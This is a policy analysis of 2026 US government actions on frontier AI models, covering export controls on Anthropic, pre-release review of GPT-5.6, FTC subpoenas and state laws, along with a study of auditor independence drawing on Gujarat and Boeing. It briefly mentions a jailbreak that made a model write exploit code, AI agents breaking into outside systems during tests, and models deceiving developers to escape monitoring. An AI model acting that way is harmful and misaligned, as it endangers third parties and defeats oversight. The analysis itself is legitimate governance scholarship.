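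On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

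Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also develops its own models, so its motives are unclear.

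Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role, but said officials had acted on their own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law didn't require them to.

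### A strained legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from Commerce that a company needs a licence for a particular export. The department often sends these letters to stop American chip companies from supplying certain Chinese customers. But extending one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter was also the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

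Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions the letter cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis. But the provision is about particular countries, so it fits badly with an order that also cut off users in Britain and Canada.

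Lawyers also doubt that using a model over the internet is an export. A customer sends a question and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote access to software isn't an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Members of Congress have proposed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

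Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the possibility of such laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing a program an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

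On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's process for identifying an emerging technology, which involves other agencies and public notice, whether it had tested all models against the same standard, and whether any other developer had received a similar letter from Commerce. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

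### The terms of release

On June 26 Commerce relaxed the order, letting selected American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it.

In between, Anthropic trained an extra filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also interrupts more harmless programming work. The company made four commitments to the government:

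- to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards when the models advance abilities relevant to national security
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse
- to supply staff and computing power for joint research
- to help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

In his letter, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments as the basis for lifting the controls and reserved the right to reimpose them if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). No statute obliges Anthropic to let officials test its next model, but it might lose the right to sell the current one if it refuses. Kessler told the House that other developers now know his bureau has tools to limit their models if they don't cooperate with the government before release.

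An 18-day suspension can cost a developer far more than the state penalties. If a model earned a hypothetical $5 million a day, its developer would lose $90 million, which is 90 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation. Commerce imposed the suspension without a hearing.

### The request to OpenAI

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (June 25, 2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

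OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave about 20 government-approved companies access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's executives said they sent the government a list of customers and received feedback, but couldn't say how officials chose among them, WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports. The company said publicly that it didn't want this to become the "long-term default", according to Fortune (2026).

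CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The administration approved a general release on July 9, after a 13-day preview. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman called the process a "collaborative back and forth" and named Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as participants.

No known law required OpenAI to wait. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily show new models to the government up to 30 days before release, and the order says it doesn't create a licensing system. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after Lutnick had taken a competitor's models offline, so it could not safely assume that refusing would have no consequences.

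| | **Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5** | **OpenAI's GPT-5.6** |
|---|---|---|
| **Government action** | Binding order, with threat of penalties | Request |
| **Timing** | Three days after release | Before release |
| **Reported concern** | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Hacking ability similar to Mythos |
| **Who kept access** | Nobody at first; selected American organisations could use Mythos 5 after two weeks | About 20 approved companies at first |
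| **Duration** | 18 days | 13 days |
| **Known terms of release** | Four commitments; Commerce may reimpose the order | Government testing; OpenAI resolved officials' concerns |

### Did officials single out Anthropic?

Britain's AI Security Institute provided independent evidence of a weakness in Fable 5. Xander Davies, who leads a team there that tries to defeat models' safeguards, posted on June 9 that his colleagues had found a jailbreak within a few hours. It got the model to give harmful answers to single questions. After two more days of work, they could sometimes make the model carry out several steps of an attack, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

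The case against the order rests largely on Anthropic's own tests. The company says it had eight other models try to exploit the one vulnerability for which Fable 5 had written attack code, and all eight succeeded. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. If so, the Amazon report showed nothing that foreign hackers couldn't already do with models Commerce left alone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though other researchers with access to the report could check it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting the company, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

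This doesn't fully answer the government's concern. Even if the bypass itself produced little of consequence, officials could reasonably have feared that a similar technique would unlock Fable 5's much greater abilities. Anthropic replies that the technique reached only borderline behaviour that its filters block as a precaution. Davies's results suggest that a determined attacker might have got further, though they don't show that anyone had reached Mythos-level abilities.

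The government's earlier treatment of Anthropic is the main reason to suspect a different motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had refused a Pentagon contract allowing any lawful use of its models, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred defence contractors from using its models in their government work.

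Anthropic challenged that designation in court. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Lin's ruling was preliminary and concerned the Pentagon, so it doesn't show why Commerce acted three months later, but it does make suspicion of Commerce more reasonable.

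Even well-informed observers disagreed about the order. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own product as dangerous.

Testing for selective enforcement requires comparing similar cases. GPT-5.6 is the closest match to Fable 5, and officials restricted it too, which counts against the theory that they cared only about Anthropic. They were much gentler with OpenAI, but a legitimate reason could explain the difference. OpenAI hadn't released its model, so officials could ask it to wait, whereas Fable 5 was already public and had a known weakness.

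Cooperation is a less convincing reason for the difference. Axios' source stressed that OpenAI had worked with the government before launch, but Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had also worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release. The statement does not mention any request to pause voluntarily before the order arrived. If officials made no such request, they gave OpenAI a chance that they did not give Anthropic.

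The best evidence would be whatever evaluation Commerce completed before June 12, but the department hasn't published it. It should show whether officials tried Amazon's technique on GPT-5.5 and other public models, and what happened. If those models performed as Anthropic says and Commerce knew it, the department would need another explanation for restricting only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If CAISI found that the technique led to more dangerous abilities, the order would look much more defensible. Outsiders also can't count how many other developers received "is informed" letters, because the letters are private.

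### Regulation by presidential power

Much of this episode fits what the law professors Meyer and Sitaraman call presidential regulation in *Presidential Regulation* (2025). A president uses his own powers, from the constitution or broadly worded statutes, to regulate business in ways that Congress didn't specifically plan. They write that the power belongs to the president, that courts review its use less closely than they review agency decisions, and that the president can skip most of the procedures that slow agencies down.

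To make a rule, an agency must normally publish a draft, let anyone comment and give reasons that a court can examine, but a president does not have to do any of this. Meyer and Sitaraman expect presidents to regulate without these steps more often, because Congress is deadlocked, theories of strong presidential power have gained support, courts have become more hostile to ambitious agency rules, and judges defer to presidents on foreign affairs. They call such regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

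Both parties do this. One of Meyer and Sitaraman's examples is President Biden's 2023 order on reporting large training runs. They wrote before the events of June 2026, but Ramzanali and Lenhart apply their idea to the restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Lutnick's action doesn't exactly fit Meyer and Sitaraman's concept of presidential regulation, which they distinguish from cases in which a president merely directs an agency. Lutnick acted under a statute that gives powers to the Commerce Department. But Congress exempted that statute from the usual public comment requirements and from most ordinary court review, so he had much of the freedom that worries them. The White House had even more freedom with OpenAI, because it issued no order that anyone could challenge.

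Officials can use this kind of power to punish a company quickly. They need only a plausible security concern, which they could raise about any advanced model, and the company loses customers while it contests the action. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that a power to approve models before release would probably hurt companies out of political favour. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute.

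The same power can help a company. A Jotwell review of the article highlights its point that a president regulating in this way decides whom to consult and "which domestic constituencies to favor". An official could approve one developer's model after two weeks and its rival's after six, without refusing either. Leading models quickly become outdated, so a month's head start could be worth a lot to the company approved first. The 20 companies that received GPT-5.6 early also had access that their competitors lacked, and officials have never published the criteria for choosing them.

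Policy made this way can also depend heavily on one person's mood. In May 2026 Trump abandoned an executive order on voluntary model reviews, and one source told Lawfare that he "just hates regulation". He signed a voluntary scheme on June 2, and ten days later his commerce secretary imposed the strictest control on an AI model in American history. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

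### Officials' financial interests

The best-documented conflict-of-interest dispute concerns David Sacks, the investor who advised Trump on AI and accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers, which allow officials to work on matters that could affect their own investments.

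Sacks rejected the report. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules, that government ethics officials had told him which kinds of AI investment to sell, and that public service had cost him money. The White House had also said that he sold or was selling nearly all the AI holdings that might create a conflict of interest. Critics say that many companies listed in his disclosures as software or hardware businesses also sell AI products.

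These facts show that Sacks could have gained from light regulation of AI in general, but not that he gained from harsh treatment of Anthropic. Hundreds of small stakes would be weak evidence of anyone's view of one developer, and he may simply have believed what he said about the company. He had also left his post as AI adviser before the June order.

The government may acquire a financial interest in a company it regulates. In July Altman confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government shareholding with the administration, which took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, it would bear 5% of any fall in the company's value that its enforcement caused, and it would have a reason to be strict with OpenAI's rivals. The talks were under way while officials decided when OpenAI could release GPT-5.6. There is no public evidence that the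 talks influenced the decision, but a regulator shouldn't be negotiating to buy part of a company whose product it is reviewing.

Political donations raise a similar question. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. Brockman has described their donations as support for policies that advance American innovation. Anthropic has funded a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI then received gentler treatment, as the studies of donors and penalties in other industries would predict. This is very weak evidence that donations made the difference, because there are only two companies to compare and the timing of their releases could be an innocent explanation.

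### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026. It confirmed the investigation only on September 30, saying it was examining risks to consumers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI.

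The subpoenas demand documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports, citing Axios. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the agency also asked for some marketing material and reportedly plans to question the companies' top executives.

Marketing material matters because the FTC has no special authority over dangerous AI. If a company told customers that its agents couldn't leave a test environment when its staff knew they could, the agency might call that deceptive. It would have a harder case against a company that took the same risk but promised nothing. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general law it enforces, but it can seek an order governing the company's future conduct, with penalties for breaking it.

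So far the FTC seems to have treated the two companies alike. Both had disclosed that their models broke into outside organisations' systems, which is a good reason to question them first. The subpoena to OpenAI is also some evidence that its ties to the administration don't protect it from all scrutiny. But the FTC hasn't named the other companies under investigation. European officials have mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, and outsiders can't tell whether the FTC has questioned those companies or whether their incidents were as serious.

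The FTC's independence from the White House is also in doubt. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on a White House AI task force that Engadget says seems more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation. Ferguson can honestly pursue both leadership and regulation, but if he drops the case against one company and not the other, the public will want to know whether the White House asked him to.

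### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". NDTV Profit listed the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, and the other five are among the largest developers. The law firm WilmerHale, writing on Mondaq, describes the meeting as an endorsement of a federal preference for self-regulation over government oversight.

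According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the signatories agreed to set up internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. Illinois law will require an independent audit from 2028, so the accord could make some checks happen sooner. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On October 4 he appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo. CBS News describes the force's job as coordinating on AI within the federal government and meeting consumers, public interest groups and others. That job could include overseeing the accord, but it doesn't give the force power to inspect a company or publish an auditor's findings.

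Officials could apply a voluntary agreement selectively, though this wouldn't be selective enforcement in the legal sense because there is nothing to enforce. They might excuse one signatory for postponing its audit and threaten another with export controls for the same delay. Clayton could make that harder by publishing what each company promised and whether it followed through. Customers or federal agencies might also come to expect the same audits from smaller developers, which had no part in negotiating the agreement.

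### California and GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of an SB 53 violation came about six weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said the framework required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving or working against its developers. It said OpenAI had released the model without them, which would violate SB 53.

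OpenAI said its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model combined high hacking ability with the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on tests and the judgment of its internal experts, it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability. The company told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had supported SB 53, said he did not find the text ambiguous. The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-term independence, because the company had relied on indirect tests. If a company's interpretation can override the words it published, the duty to follow a framework means little. But a judge might accept a reasonable interpretation that the company's own experts had applied before the release, particularly if OpenAI had records to prove it.

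OpenAI could also argue that GPT-5.3-Codex fell below SB 53's compute threshold, though it doesn't seem to have done so publicly. The company hasn't published the model's training compute. If the model was below the threshold, the attorney general would have to argue that OpenAI's promises bound it anyway or that the company had made misleading statements about them.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors often give that answer, and outsiders cannot tell whether the office is investigating, accepted OpenAI's explanation, privately asked for a clearer framework or never looked at the complaint. These possibilities would have very different implications for selective enforcement.

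In October 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after the company made several commitments, including one to stay in the state. Officials who have worked to keep an employer in the state have some reason to avoid driving it away. But Bonta also obtained safety commitments in the negotiations, and his office knows more about OpenAI than about most developers, which could make it easier to bring a case against the company.

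Bonta also acted publicly against a large developer in January 2026, when he opened an investigation into xAI over sexual images that its Grok chatbot made of real people without their consent. Two days later he demanded that the company stop. That case involved identifiable victims and different laws, so it isn't a fair comparison with a dispute over the wording of a safety framework. A better comparison would be a case in which another large developer departed from its framework in a similar way, but no such public case exists.

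The hacking incidents of summer 2026 may not have triggered SB 53's reporting duty either, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test, and nobody reported an injury. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the company had to notify the state. Any report it filed will appear publicly only in anonymised totals, which California is due to start publishing in 2027.

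State officials have also used older laws. In October 2026, the day before the FTC's subpoenas, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law. A company with no case against it under SB 53 may therefore still have faced state enforcement under other laws, though the suit doesn't show how any state will enforce its AI statute.

### The start of registration in New York

New York has had even less time, since the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. WXXI News, a public broadcaster in Rochester, reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November. Public reports don't make clear which companies have filed, or whether the new office in the Department of Financial Services has questioned any filing.

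A company could be missing from the first list because it filed late, didn't operate a covered model in New York, or chose not to file. The office could tell which by asking every developer that might be covered for its compute and revenue figures. If it asks only some of them, it should record why, because from January it can treat a missing statement as a violation.

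## Can outside auditors resist the firms they check?

A regulator with few technical staff can rely on private assessors to inspect developers. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would license the organisations that carry out the most demanding assessments. But an assessor that depends on a developer for income may be as easy to influence as an official. The best evidence on this comes from factories in India, where auditors became far more honest once the factories no longer chose or paid them. Neither California's new laws on AI auditors nor the federal bill stops developers from choosing and paying their own auditors.

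### Why it matters who hires the assessor

When a developer hires its own assessor, the assessor can lose its next contract for writing a critical report. This gives it a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe. If developers drop the assessors that cause trouble, the more lenient ones will stay in business.

An assessor that cares only about money will report honestly when

p × L > r × V

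Here p is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and L is what the assessor would then lose. The variable r is the extra chance of losing the client after a critical report, and V is the value of that client's future business.

Suppose an assessor has two clients, each worth $20 million in future profit. A critical report raises the chance of losing one of them from 10% to 60%, so honesty has an expected cost of 0.5 × $20 million, or $10 million. If the assessor would lose its licence, and therefore both clients, when a false report is exposed, it stands to lose $40 million. Honesty is then more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 25%. An assessor may stay honest out of conscience when the chance is lower, but a legislature can't count on that.

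Licensing raises L, and repeating the assessor's tests raises p. If the developer can't choose its assessor, r falls to almost nothing, so even a small chance of exposure is enough to deter misconduct.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required private pollution audits since 1996. Auditors visit each plant three times a year and send their measurements to the plant and to the state's Pollution Control Board. The system already had some safeguards, according to J-PAL, a research centre based at MIT. A committee accredited the auditors, who couldn't sell consulting services to plants they audited. No team could carry out more than 15 audits a year, and the authorities could in principle decertify an inaccurate auditor. But each plant still chose and paid its auditor.

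In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a new auditing system on plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. According to J-PAL, they randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one. For the selected plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams rechecked 20% of the audits. In the second year, the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

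Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a Harvard Business School summary for managers, says instead that false reports were 80% more likely under the old system. That understates the result, since an 80% drop means false reports had been five times as common.

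Many of the auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned to them but kept underreporting at the plants that hired them. The difference therefore came mainly from incentives rather than the honesty of particular auditors.

Plants under the new system also cut their actual emissions, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. The drop was modest, and it probably depended partly on the board's power to punish plants, because a truthful report has little effect if the regulator ignores it.

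Duflo and her co-authors introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The Pollution Control Board was convinced enough to require random assignment in new guidelines in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### What an AI audit system could copy

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy because it doesn't require many assessors. Developers could pay a levy into a public fund, and an agency would use the fund to pay the assessors. If ten developers each needed a $10 million assessment every year, the fund would need $100 million a year, or 0.1% of the developers' revenue if they earned a combined $100 billion a year.

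Random assignment is harder when few organisations can do the work. Suppose three can competently assess an advanced model, but one can't assess a particular developer because its staff recently worked there, which leaves two in the draw. The developer can't predict which it will get, but it can court both by offering jobs to their staff or free computing to their researchers. Even so, it couldn't dismiss an assessor for writing a critical report. An agency could also rotate assessors every few years, though each new one would need time to learn the developer's systems.

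Rechecks would need only a small team. If ten developers each had two reports a year, rechecking a fifth of the reports would mean four rechecks a year. In the earlier example, this wouldn't be enough to keep an assessor honest if the developer still chose the assessor. A 20% chance of losing $40 million is an expected loss of $8 million, which is less than the $10 million that honesty would cost the assessor. If an agency chose the assessor, the same rechecks would be more than enough.

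Pollution is also easier to check than AI risk. In Gujarat, a second team could measure emissions from the same chimney. A second AI assessor could rerun a test on the same version of a model, or use logs to check that the developer ran the tests it claimed to. But the assessor couldn't measure the true probability of a catastrophe, so an agency could pay bonuses for accuracy only on the parts of a report that someone else can check.

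### Boeing and delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft makers do some certification work on its behalf. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected which of its employees would check its designs against federal safety rules. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, while the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff.

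The FAA delegated more of the certification work as Boeing developed the 737 MAX. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the aircraft. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move part of the tail at one time from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA engineers didn't know about the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

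The House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, secrecy by its managers and very weak oversight by the FAA. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds when the software activated unexpectedly. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

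These employees depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Delegation therefore failed partly because information didn't get from the company to the FAA. Sending more experts to work at Boeing wouldn't have helped unless they could report to the FAA safely.

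Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer selects for this work, and managers face penalties for interfering with them. Before delegating decisions about critical new features, the agency must also review the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation harder, but that the company could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

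Delegation has a serious defence. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary also concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective overall. The FAA had used delegation for decades while American air travel became very safe. An AI agency would have fewer experts than the FAA, which would give it even more reason to delegate but also make it harder to notice what its delegates had missed.

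### Private governance and California's two laws

Dean Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that choose to join. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball argues that an ordinary government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competing bodies could try out different standards and methods of checking.

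Charlie Bullock's warning about evaluators competing to be the least bothersome also applies here. Ball recognises the risk of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. Those safeguards matter more because legal protection makes a lenient certificate more valuable to a developer.

At the time, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI. The California Senate Rules Committee's bill analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists Fathom as the bill's source. The early version of the bill was close to Ball's idea. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

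Legislators later removed that legal advantage. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* describes a middle version that would have created a state commission to set a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", but legislators dropped the commission too. The law that the governor signed on September 9, 2026, is much weaker. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the final text, shows that the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by 2028 for independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risk. No developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

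SB 813 lets the developer pay its assessor at reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must create procedures for suspending or removing an assessor, for example over a conflict of interest. Each assessor sends the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and funding, but doesn't have to send them its findings about any developer.

The law also lets the industry help set the standards. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how models work, and one company might object to a standard that a rival designed to suit itself. But the companies all have an interest in standards that are easy to meet.

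A companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider range of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI law must first join a public register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't check their own earlier work, and they can't accept an audit if a financial or business tie would reasonably impair their independence. They also can't assign anyone who had an important role in the work under review during the previous 12 months. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

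Earlier versions of AB 1405 would also have banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law forbids them to seek or accept one only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore finish a favourable report and start discussing a job with the client soon afterwards. The hope of a job could bias the audit even without an agreement, as the patent examiners who favoured their future employers had no known agreement with them. A longer ban, though, would risk deterring specialists from becoming auditors.

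The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature, arguing that AI auditing lacked objective standards and that a register would encourage audits of doubtful quality, Citizen Portal reports. The objection has some merit because the law requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones exist. The cost might also be substantial, as an earlier version would have cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

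Together the two laws provide official recognition, conflict-of-interest rules and a way to remove bad assessors. Gujarat had all of these before the experiment, and most of its auditors' clean reports on particle pollution were still false. California's safeguards may work better if the state enforces them strictly, but the client still decides whether to rehire the auditor. Under AB 1405, the audit report goes to the client, with no general duty to send it to the state.

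### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), goes considerably further. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties increase with company size.

| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Any | None required |
| **Large frontier developer** | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
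| **Very large frontier developer** | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

A company enters a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue and spending thresholds. A developer with $4 billion in revenue and $30 billion in spending would avoid the strictest assessment, however powerful its models were. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

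The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. For the licensed assessment, an outside organisation must judge whether the framework is good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about that if only one of them expected the model to speed up medical research. A developer could then improve its chances of a favourable assessment by hiring the more optimistic one.

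The bill tries to keep the licensed organisations independent. They would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, disclose their funding and check their staff for conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the organisation could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. Assessors would therefore have a strong reason to document the problems they find.

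The reporting rules also address the kind of silence that occurred at Boeing. A licensed organisation must report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously. If it finds that its earlier conclusion no longer holds, it must submit a new report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The developer must give the organisation access to records, staff and systems, and the report must describe any important limits on that access.

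The Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. That resembles Gujarat's rechecks, but it would be optional and not random. Officials might never order one, or might do so only for companies they disliked. A rule requiring reassessment of a fifth of all reports, chosen by lottery, would prevent both.

The bill also protects assessors from most lawsuits. Victims could sue a licensed organisation only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small organisation probably couldn't risk assessing a model that might cause billions of dollars in damage. But the immunity removes a penalty for careless work, which leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main deterrent.

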